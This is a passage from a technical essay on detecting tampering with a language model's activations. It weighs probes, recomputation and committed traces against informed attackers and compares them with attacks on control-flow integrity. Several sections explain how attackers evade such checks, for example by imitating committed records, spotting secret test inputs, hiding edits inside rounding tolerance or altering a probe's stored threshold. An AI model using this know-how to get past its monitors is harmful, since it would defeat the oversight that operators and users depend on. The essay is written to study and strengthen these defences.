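The operator repeats only about 1% of the forward passes and gets nearly the same result as from a single check with a false positive rate of 0.001%, because the two rates multiply (1% of 0.1%). The operator could also use a more sensitive first check. If it flagged 5% of honest requests, the operator would recompute about 50,000 requests a day and be left with about 50 false alarms.

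The two checks' false alarm rates multiply only if their false alarms have unrelated causes. An odd prompt may set off the first check, but the trusted copy will produce the same odd activations, so the recomputation should clear it. A new type of processor, however, could set off both checks because its rounding errors are unfamiliar.

Behaviour monitors already work in stages. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommended probes as a first line of defence, followed by a more expensive analysis of whatever they flag. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds: the probe classified the clear cases, and a language model classified only those in between. This combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists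 activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the case, two layers of automated investigation and then people.

Later stages cannot recover a case that the first one missed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* includes a simulation that assumes 1% of the material an AI system gets from its tools contains an attack, and that the second check catches every attack it receives. Even so, in applications that were new to the probes, the standard probe and the second check together stopped 87% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 74% when the probe was trained to raise fewer false alarms.

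## How well do the checks hold against someone who knows them?

In most of the tests so far, the attacker did not know about the check, so the detection rates describe only the tampered runs that researchers happened to produce. An attacker who knows the check, which security researchers call an adaptive attacker, will look for a run that it misses. A check that catches 99% of a test collection can still miss an entire kind of change that the collection left out, just as the Gemma model trained to report steering missed most vectors unlike those it was trained on.

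The designers of control-flow integrity assumed that an attacker could change any of a program's data. Research on neural networks has often assumed much weaker attackers. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) reviewed 14 detectors of altered images and found that the vast majority had been tested only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors completely. Researchers have since defeated activation monitors on language models too.

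### NIC against a fully informed attacker

NIC is one of the 14 detectors, but Ma and colleagues did test it against an adaptive attacker. The attacker knew the dataset, the classifier and every detail of NIC, including its training. To make the attack harder, Ma and colleagues trained three versions of NIC and took a majority vote.

When they kept the attack's search within limits borrowed from earlier work, it failed on every picture. Without those limits, it succeeded 97% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues stress how much harder the attack had become. On MNIST, it needed 1.4 times the distortion and 1,200 times the time, but these figures have different baselines:

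- The successful pictures had an average distortion of 3.98, compared with 2.80 for pictures that fooled feature squeezing, another detector.
- Making one picture took about 1 second with no detector, 420 seconds with one version of NIC and 1,200 seconds with three.

Many of the resulting pictures were too distorted for people to recognise, which matters if a person might look at them. Nobody looks at a language model's activations, so extra distortion there protects the model only if a check detects it. The extra time is also a modest obstacle, since 1,200 seconds is 20 minutes on a desktop computer. The delay could deter someone who needs thousands of altered pictures, but probably not someone who needs one.

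### Imitating a committed record

Liu had more success with committed traces, in which a provider fixes a record of the model's active features before the verifier chooses what to inspect. The dishonest provider in these tests knew the probes, the scoring rule and the threshold, and could train a cheaper model to imitate the advertised one's record. The check rejected all 17 attackers in the main comparison. The closest imitations of this kind also became worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, where higher is worse:

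| Advertised model | Score of the imitation | Increase in the cheaper model's perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.78 times the threshold | 1.55-fold |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.2 times the threshold | 436-fold |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.1 times the threshold | 30-fold |

The two Gemma imitations were useless as substitutes, but the Qwen one was only moderately damaged. Giving the attacker more access to the check's internals did not lower the Qwen score any further. Liu also calculated the best score a provider could get by inventing its record without running the advertised model. For Qwen, that score was 29.3 times the threshold.

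These attackers had small budgets, however. Training the closest Qwen imitation took at most about 24 minutes on one graphics processor and cost about 32 cents. Doubling the capacity and the number of training steps produced a worse score, which is somewhat reassuring, but a large provider could spend far more. Liu makes no claim about attackers who retrain the whole model or about models with more than 9 billion parameters. A provider can also pass the check by running the advertised model just to produce the record, and Liu measured the cost of doing so on only one setup.

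Small changes were much harder to detect. Liu simulated weakened attackers by mixing 0.1% of a substitute with 99.9% of the advertised model. The AUC was between 0.61 and 0.66 for three of the four substitutes, not much better than guessing, and 0.94 for the fourth. A weak steering vector might also be hard to detect, since it would change the record only slightly.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

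Detecting an altered picture sounds easier than classifying it correctly, because the detector only has to reject it. Tramèr proved that it isn't much easier. Suppose a detector is reliable up to a distance of 8, meaning that it either rejects or correctly classifies every picture within 8 of a normal one. We can use it to build a classifier that is reliable up to a distance of 4:

1. Take a picture that an attacker has moved by up to 4.
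2. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's answer.
3. If not, search all pictures within 4 of it for one that the detector accepts. The original is among them, so the search succeeds.
4. Use the detector's answer for that picture. It is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original, so the answer is correct.

The search would take far too long for this classifier to be usable in practice, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a claim to detect almost every attack should be as surprising as a claim to classify almost every attacked picture correctly.

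By this standard, 12 of the 14 detectors had implausibly good results. NIC's results on CIFAR-10 imply a classifier that gets at least 96% of pictures right under attack, when the best one at the time got 85%. For ImageNet, the figures are 68% and 55%. Either Ma and colleagues had made a breakthrough in classification, or NIC's detection rates don't hold for every attack of that size. The theorem doesn't show which is true, but the results of their own adaptive test make the second more likely.

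### When a hidden change can be found

A backdoor is a change to a model that alters its answer on a particular input, called the trigger, and almost nowhere else. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They described the problem as a game:

1. The attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, and a source of inputs.
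2. Chance picks the trigger from that source.
3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε, the fraction of answers the attacker changes, is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the family of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every combination of yes and no answers. If d is 100, the attacker would have to change far fewer than 1% of answers for the defender to be safe. The defender relearns the function from small random samples, which rarely include a changed answer, and takes a vote among the results to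 decide what the answer should be.

When computing power is realistically limited, whether a fast defence exists depends on the kind of function. One exists if a fast algorithm can learn the functions from examples. For general logic circuits of manageable size, however, Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on two cryptographic assumptions. If both hold, an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no fast defender can find the change.

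Checking internal values for unusual patterns may not help either. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read, in which a formula should answer yes only when its last two inputs are both yes. The altered formula gives a different answer on only one possible input. Even on that input, every logic gate receives a combination of values that occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would find nothing unusual.

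Some families of functions are easier to defend. In a decision tree, for example, a backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve an unusually long series of questions. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the questions.

### What carries over to edited activations

These theorems are about altered inputs and altered functions, so their assumptions only partly fit someone who edits activations:

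| Assumption | Does it hold for edited activations? |
|---|---|
| The attacker can move the input only a limited distance (Tramèr) | Only if the attacker keeps the edit small |
| The detector sees only the altered input (Tramèr) | Yes for a probe on one state, but no for recomputation from the original text |
| Chance picks the trigger (Christiano and colleagues) | No, the attacker chooses which requests to alter |
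| The altered system nearly always agrees with the original (Christiano and colleagues) | Yes if the attacker alters a few conversations, but no if they steer every request |
| The defender has no clean original (Christiano and colleagues) | No, if the operator keeps a trusted copy of the weights |

Tramèr's argument works for any measure of distance, so the "picture" could be the state at one layer and the "classifier" could be the remaining layers. If a probe caught every harmful edit up to some size on a task with a fixed set of answers, there would also be a slow way to recover the right answer after any edit up to half that size. This is a reason to doubt very high detection rates for statistical checks on a single state.

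Neither theorem limits a verifier who recomputes the run from the actual text with trusted weights. Christiano and colleagues note that even their scrambled circuit would be easy to defend if the defender had the secret key used to build it. But their encouraging results don't apply to such a verifier either, because they depend on the trigger being chosen at random.

### Secret tests are easy to recognise

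Defenders can respond to adaptive attackers by keeping part of the check secret or choosing it at random. Liu tested secrecy by hiding 32 of the 96 probes from an attacker who trained against the other 64. The attacker's score was 54.56 on the known probes and 57.92 on the hidden ones, a difference of about 6%. Secrecy made little difference, but this attack was already failing badly, and Liu did not repeat the test with the closest imitation.

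Several methods check a remote model by sending it secret test pictures, designed so that their labels are likely to change if anyone alters the model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Fingerprinting Paradox* that the more sensitive these pictures are to alterations, the easier they are to distinguish from ordinary ones. A provider that recognises a test can answer it with an untouched copy of the model.

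Let Δ be the difference between how often tampering changes the label of a test picture and how often it changes the label of an ordinary one. The provider's best possible accuracy at recognising tests, counting test and ordinary pictures equally, is then at least:

(1 + Δ) / 2

If tampering changes the labels of 50% of test pictures and 10% of ordinary ones, Δ is 0.4 and the provider can reach at least 70%. The theorem gives only a minimum, and the providers in the experiments did much better. When they knew which method was in use, they recognised its pictures with an average AUC of 0.989 or higher for each of the five methods. The table shows how many pictures a verifier would then need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels:

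| Test pictures | Labels changed by tampering | Changed labels the verifier still sees | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.36% | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |
| IBSF | 45.76% | 0.0163% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.35% | 0.3844% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.80% | 0.6059% | 2,589 |
| SSF | 12.99% | 0.0104% | 151,400 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7.10% | 7.01% | 221 |

Ordinary pictures were the least sensitive of all but became the most efficient test. Sensitivity only partly explains how easy the pictures are to recognise, since SSF's were among the easiest despite being the least sensitive of the five. Hoque and colleagues think much of what makes the pictures recognisable comes from how the methods generate them.

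They also designed test pictures that were harder to recognise. The provider spotted only 60.5% of them, but tampering changed just 7.19% of their labels, hardly more than for ordinary pictures. Specially designed pictures still outperformed ordinary ones in a few cases where the provider had prepared for a different method. For example, PublicCheck needed only 66 pictures against a provider that had learned to recognise MiSentry's.

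These experiments used image classifiers that returned only a label, so the numbers don't apply directly to language models. The theorem is still a reason to prefer audits like *IMMACULATE*, whose requests look like any other user's, over checks that use a fixed test input.

### Random choices work better after the run

A provider cannot recognise a test that the verifier has not chosen yet. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in AFTUNE, a system for auditing both training and everyday use of a model. As in sampled layerwise proofs, the provider commits to activations before learning which parts will be checked. In AFTUNE, the customer chooses the blocks of layers to check, and protected hardware on the provider's side recomputes them.

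Jin and colleagues assume that the provider understands the whole design and controls everything outside the protected hardware. The provider still can't tell from the design which blocks the customer will choose, but a small sample can easily miss a single altered block. Liu puts the overhead of AFTUNE at 14–83%, far more than that of committed traces.

NIC chose at random among three detectors, all of which the attacker could study in advance. The random choice made the attack take about three times as long as an attack on a single detector. Tramèr leaves open whether randomness can make a detector fundamentally more robust, and warns that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

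### How much room does an exact check leave?

An attacker cannot pass an exact check just by making the activations look normal, but a change small enough to fall within the check's rounding tolerance will pass. For example, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, a 2026 paper on checking attention with random coefficients, explicitly treats any change within its measured error budget as noise.

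Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, tested whether an informed attacker could do anything useful with that room. In their system, anyone who recomputes a result and disagrees with it can start a dispute, which narrows the disagreement down to a single operation. Their attackers knew the tolerances and altered intermediate values during the run, so this is a direct test of edited activations. It covered an image classifier, two language models and an image generator. The outcome depended on how the researchers set the tolerance:

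- With a tolerance measured from honest runs on several types of processor, no attack succeeded and there were no false alarms, even when the researchers made the tolerance three times as large.
- With a tolerance calculated from the worst possible rounding error, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. For transformers, this tolerance was 100 to 1,000 times as large as the measured one.

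Yao and colleagues also found that small permitted changes at many steps did not naturally add up to a wrong answer. This is the best published evidence that a check can withstand an informed attacker who edits activations. However, the tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and a check on a model running in bfloat16 would have to allow larger changes. The measured tolerance also relies on a committee with an honest majority to settle disputes.

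A measured tolerance may also fail on unusual inputs. Suppose an output is the sum of 1,000 and −999. Rounding to bfloat16 turns −999 into −1,000, so the output becomes 0 instead of 1, an error as large as the correct answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proves that some inputs will push an honest run outside any fixed tolerance of the usual kind. An attacker could therefore write a prompt that causes a false alarm. Rounding also depends on which requests share a batch, so the alarms could leak information about other customers.

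*FlashProve-Next* recommends calculating a guaranteed tolerance for each input instead. That prevents rounding from causing false alarms, but worst-case tolerances like these let some attacks through in the tests by Yao and colleagues.

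## What did attacks on control-flow integrity teach, and does it carry over?

Informed attackers have tested control-flow integrity for much longer than they have tested any neural check. Abadi and colleagues published the idea in 2005, and from 2014 onwards a series of studies showed how to bypass implementations of it, each by disproving an assumption that defenders had made. None of these studies is about neural networks, so any parallel between the two fields is an inference unless a study of neural checks supports it.

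### Blocking 98% of destinations was not enough

An ideal version of CFI gives every indirect jump its own short list of legal destinations. Making those lists requires a complete control-flow graph, which is hard to get without the source code, and enforcing them could slow a program by a quarter or more. Developers therefore merged the lists. bin-CFI used two labels for a whole program, and CCFIR used three. Under these looser rules, a return can go to almost any instruction that follows a call, even if that call was to a different function.

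The loose policies still blocked more than 98% of possible destinations, counting every byte of executable code as one. In *Out Of Control*, Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2014) showed that the remaining destinations can be enough for an attacker. They examined three versions of CFI and built a working attack on Internet Explorer 8 that followed all the rules of the strictest, CCFIR. The attack reused code fragments already in the browser's memory. They found suitable fragments in Firefox 24, Acrobat Reader XI and Microsoft Office 2013 too.

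Some defences of the time combined a loose policy with a search for suspicious behaviour, for example by inspecting the processor's record of its most recent jumps. Researchers including Davi, Lehmann and colleagues, in *Stitching the Gadgets* (2014), defeated these defences. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues, 2015) describes how the attacks avoided looking suspicious, so that only the loose policy restricted them.

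Carlini and colleagues also explain why the percentage was misleading. If CFI rules out 99% of the destinations in a program with 10 megabytes of code, about 100,000 remain, and an attacker may need only a handful. They tested this on a tiny program with a deliberate flaw. A loose policy cut its possible destinations by 99%, from about 1.85 million to 19,611, but five of the remaining code fragments were enough to achieve every goal the researchers had set, including running any code they liked.

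After these attacks, research shifted towards stricter lists. Göktaş and colleagues did not dispute that even loose CFI makes attacks harder, but called for an additional runtime check that each function returns to its caller.

The neural counterpart is probably a learned region of normal activations that is too wide. With one stored pattern and an allowed distance of 2, the monitor by Cheng and colleagues accepts fewer than one in a billion of the possible patterns of 40 neurons, but it ignores how large the activations are. The share of states a check excludes is therefore a poor guide to whether it still accepts a harmful one.

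Narrowing the region can catch more attacks, but it can also flag correct behaviour. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Binary-Level CFI Techniques* (2024) describes the same tradeoff in shortening the list of allowed targets for CFI on compiled programs.

### Even a perfect list left room

Carlini and colleagues then studied the best possible fixed policy, which they defined as one that permits a jump only if some normal run of the program makes the same jump. Nobody knows how to build such a policy, so they planned attacks on six real programs and confirmed by hand that every jump in the attacks also occurs in normal use. Their attacker could write to memory at only one moment, while Abadi and colleagues had allowed for changes at any time.

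| Program | Does the known bug still give control of memory? | Can an attacker with that control run any code? | The same, with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | yes | yes | no |
| Apache | no | yes | yes |
| smbclient | yes | yes | yes |
| Wireshark | yes | yes | yes |
| Xpdf | unknown | yes | no |
| MySQL | unknown | yes | no |

A "no" in the last column means only that the researchers found no way to do it. CFI stopped the Apache attack because the bug no longer gave the attacker anything useful. The researchers concluded that powerful attacks remained possible on the other five programs, but for Xpdf and MySQL they could not reproduce the published exploit and assumed that the attacker already controlled memory.

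CFI helped least with smbclient, a program that sends a user's commands to a file server. An attacker who controls its memory can make it send any command the user could have sent, and sending those commands is legal behaviour for the program.

A fixed policy checks each jump without reference to earlier ones, so it permits sequences of legal jumps that no normal run would contain. A shadow stack adds the missing history for returns, and in three of the six programs this was enough to stop the attacker from running arbitrary code. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI is not secure without one. But shadow stacks slowed programs down, which helps explain why some developers had left them out. *Losing Control* (Conti, Crane and colleagues, 2015) cites an average slowdown of 9.7% for protecting returns, compared with 4.0% for indirect calls.

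For a neural network, the equivalent of the perfect list would accept a state only if some prompt produces it. This list would improve on its CFI counterpart in one respect, because Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost never produces such a state exactly. But a real check has to tolerate rounding, which could let some steered states pass. A patch that copies a complete state from another run, like (4, 9) in the toy network, would pass even without any tolerance.

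The formula that Christiano and colleagues describe is direct evidence that separate checks on small parts can fail together, but nobody has shown how often this happens in a trained network.

The smbclient case suggests another difficulty for language models. People legitimately ask a general-purpose model for so many kinds of text that a list of its normal states may rule out very little of what an attacker wants.

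### Harm without an illegal jump

Security researchers had known for years that CFI leaves most of a program's data unprotected. In one well-known example, a file server's privileges depended on a stored user number, and an attacker who changed that number gained full control of the system's files without causing any illegal jumps. But such attacks seemed limited to altering or leaking a few important values.

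Hu, Shinde and colleagues (2016) showed in *Data-Oriented Programming* that an attacker who alters only data can make a program's ordinary instructions carry out a computation of the attacker's choice. They searched nine programs and found 7,518 short pieces of code that could serve as building blocks, and confirmed that an attacker could reach 1,273 of them through known bugs. Eight of the nine programs had the blocks needed to simulate arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed this fully for two.

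Hu and colleagues also completed three attacks. One turned a server into a bot that took instructions over the network, in an exchange of more than 700 messages. Another changed the permissions on read-only memory to get past a particular CFI scheme, although the attack never made an illegal jump. They advised designers of future control-flow defences to assume an attacker who can already compute anything and access the program's memory.

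Defenders can also protect the data, but this slows the program. Carlini and colleagues mention SoftBound, which stops a program from reading or writing beyond the memory set aside for a value but increases running time by 67%. They also suggest that an improved form of data-flow integrity, which checks whether the data a program reads was written by a permitted part of the code, might stop their own attacks.

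Another defence is to look for unusual behaviour. *Program Anomaly Detection Against Data-Oriented Attacks* presents statistical models of how often a program normally does certain things, since an attack on data often changes those frequencies. It also presents a detector that uses the processor's trace of a run, and demonstrates it on an attack against a real file server. These frequency models are close to the statistical invariants that researchers use for neural networks. According to the survey *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, these threats are still inadequately addressed.

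Activations are data, so the closest parallel to tampering with them is the attacks by Hu and colleagues, which altered data while every jump stayed legal. In the puzzle experiments by Shih and colleagues, the layers after the edit likewise worked correctly. It is less certain that an altered state can also look normal to a well-built statistical check. An attacker may not need to build a general computation, because a single vector can be enough to change a model's answer.

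### The check relied on values an attacker could change

The proof by Abadi and colleagues assumed that attackers could not reach the registers that a check uses. Conti and colleagues found that two major compilers, LLVM and GCC, had accidentally violated this assumption. A processor has only a few registers, so compilers often save their contents to the stack and restore them later. The CFI checks depended on some of these saved values, and the stack is writable memory, so an attacker could change a saved value to get an illegal destination approved.

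In a 64-bit version of the Chromium browser, about 120,000 of the 460,000 checks on indirect calls (26%) appeared vulnerable. The researchers did not confirm each one by hand, but an attack needs only one vulnerable check, and they carried out such an attack. They also wrote a patch for LLVM that recalculates the value instead of restoring the saved copy. It slowed test programs by only 0.46% on average and 1.19% at most.

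The study describes two more weak points. The 32-bit Windows kernel returned to a program using an address stored in memory that the program could write to, and CFI did not check that address. Some shadow stacks were hidden at an unpredictable address instead of being physically protected, so an attacker who could read memory could find them. Conti and colleagues advise developers of new defences to "never trust values from writable memory".

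A probe's weights and threshold probably have the same weakness on a compromised inference server. No one has published a test of an attack that alters a neural check's stored values, but such an attack would presumably be easier than finding a steering vector that the check misses.

### A gap between the check and the jump

Compilers can also undo the precaution of copying an address into a register before checking it. When a program chooses between many cases, the compiler may produce code that reads a value from memory once to check it and again to decide where to jump. The compiler's rules allow this because both reads give the same result when nobody is attacking the program.

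In *WarpAttack*, Xu, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in widely used programs. They counted 1,024 instances in Chrome on Fedora Linux but only 24 on Windows. About 3% of the reports were false positives. They showed that an attacker who changes the value between the two reads can take control of Firefox. Four of the six CFI implementations they studied were vulnerable, including those in the LLVM, GCC and Microsoft compilers.

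Mozilla and Microsoft acknowledged the problem, and the Chromium team rated it as medium severity. The Linux kernel team confirmed that its version of CFI did not cover this type of jump. The kernel was safe anyway because its developers had already told the compiler not to produce such jumps, as a precaution against a different group of attacks.

Shadow stacks had a timing problem too. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) reports that LLVM removed its shadow stack for x86-64 processors because an attacker with the right timing might change a return address. Fixing this would have slowed programs too much. LLVM kept the shadow stack for 64-bit Arm processors, which don't have this problem.

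A neural check could have the same kind of gap if it reads the activations at a different time from the next layer, and checksums already have one between multiplications. Altenbernd and colleagues could not check part of the attention calculation. This was a gap in coverage rather than an attack, but it arose in a similar way, from an optimisation made without regard to the check.

### Where to keep the checker

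One remedy is to put the checker's data in read-only memory or build the check into the processor. Read-only memory is safe only as long as nobody can change its permissions, as the third attack by Hu and colleagues showed.

Another approach is control-flow attestation, in which a device sends a separate verifier evidence of the path its program took, and the verifier decides whether that path was acceptable. *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) compares attestation with CFI and considers whether one device could use both. A check on the device can stop an illegal jump before it happens, whereas a remote verifier usually detects it only afterwards but is much harder for the attacker to reach.

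The evidence must also come from something the attacker does not control, or the verifier may approve a forgery. The same applies to fingerprints of a neural network's activations. Moving a probe or a trusted copy of the weights to another machine protects the checker, but an attacker who controls the server could still send it forged evidence. Trusted hardware on the server could prevent this.

### Strict policies broke working programs

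The last assumption was that developers would adopt a strong policy once one existed. In *CONFIRM*, Xu, Ghaffarinia and colleagues (2019) tested how well CFI handles programming techniques found in everyday software. They estimated that 47% of the features most likely to cause compatibility problems were either not fully supported or protected too weakly to stop common threats. Some of these features are extremely common, such as code that responds to button clicks.

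Houy and Bartel scanned programs and libraries for CFI a decade after production compilers began offering it in 2014. They found it in about 29% of the compiled files in Android 13 and in fewer than 1% of those in the Ubuntu and Debian versions of Linux. Their scanner can miss up to 17% of protected files, but most files would still lack CFI after correcting for that. Becker, Hollick and Classen (2024), in *SoK*, likewise report that adoption is lacking and that deployed systems are far behind the research.

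Newer tools try to keep the strict policy and make as few exceptions as possible. Houy, Kreyssig and Bartel (2025), in *CFIghter*, describe one that works in rounds:

1. Compile the program with and without CFI.
2. Run the program's own tests on both versions.
3. Find the legitimate calls that CFI blocked.
4. Exempt only those places from the strict check, then repeat.

In util-linux, a large collection of basic Linux tools, this repaired 95.8% of the false violations and kept strict checks at more than 89% of the indirect jumps. The tool can only repair violations that the tests trigger, so a rarely used feature might still crash in use. Each exemption also makes the program easier to attack at that point.

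Neural checks are likely to come under the same pressure, though this too is an inference. An operator tired of false alarms will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the check off. Inspecting only a few layers or requests to save computation is also similar to how developers of loose CFI gave up precision for speed.

The survey by Burow and colleagues compared many CFI schemes and found that the more precise ones were only slightly slower. Some of the precision that developers gave up may therefore have slowed programs less than they feared.

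### What CFI still stops

CFI still limits attackers despite these attacks. Without it, an attacker who controls an indirect jump can choose from millions of destinations. With a modern version, most indirect jumps in a complex program have fewer than ten legal destinations and a few have around 100, according to Xu, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues. Attackers must now search each program for something useful within those limits, which sometimes doesn't exist.

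The web server nginx, for example, has a master process that can start other programs, and worker processes that handle requests from the internet. No legal path leads from a worker's code to the function that starts a program. Carlini and colleagues therefore believe that, with CFI and a shadow stack, an attacker who takes over a worker's memory cannot use that function, even though nobody designed CFI to separate the two kinds of process.

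A neural check that an expert can evade might have similar value if it catches crude tampering and accidental faults, the latter of which the monitor by Geissler and colleagues detects. A check on distance could push attackers towards smaller steering vectors. These might have less effect on the model, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Where the comparison breaks down

CFI has to work with an estimate of what a program may do. Göktaş and colleagues note that a perfect control-flow graph is often impossible to compute, and even a perfect one permits many paths. For a standard transformer, a verifier with the right weights and the actual input can instead check the steps one by one. The failed assumptions therefore affect the two kinds of neural check very differently:

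| What CFI's defenders assumed | Statistical check on a single state | Recomputation from the actual input |
|---|---|---|
| A short enough list leaves attackers nothing useful | Fails if the normal region is too wide | Permits one result, plus a rounding tolerance |
| Each step can be judged without its history | Accepts a normal state from another run | Uses the history, because it starts from the input |
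| A legal path means safe behaviour | May accept a harmful state that looks normal | Compares the data themselves |
| The attacker cannot reach the checker | Fails if the checker shares the server | Protects the checker, but the server still supplies the evidence |
| Developers will accept the cost | Depends on false alarms | Requires roughly a second forward pass |

Most of these entries are inferences, but tests by Yao and colleagues support the first one for recomputation. Some attacks in those tests got past the loose tolerance, but none got past the measured one. A rounding tolerance in effect defines a set of permitted results, and that set can be too large, as the lists in early CFI were.

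Neural networks also allow more time for checking. A CFI check has a few billionths of a second to act before the jump happens. A language model's reply is harmless until someone reads it or another program acts on it, so an operator can hold back an important reply while a second machine repeats the computation.

However, if the attacker is an insider who can rewrite the code that runs the checks, a check on the same server starts with less protection than CFI had in any of these studies.
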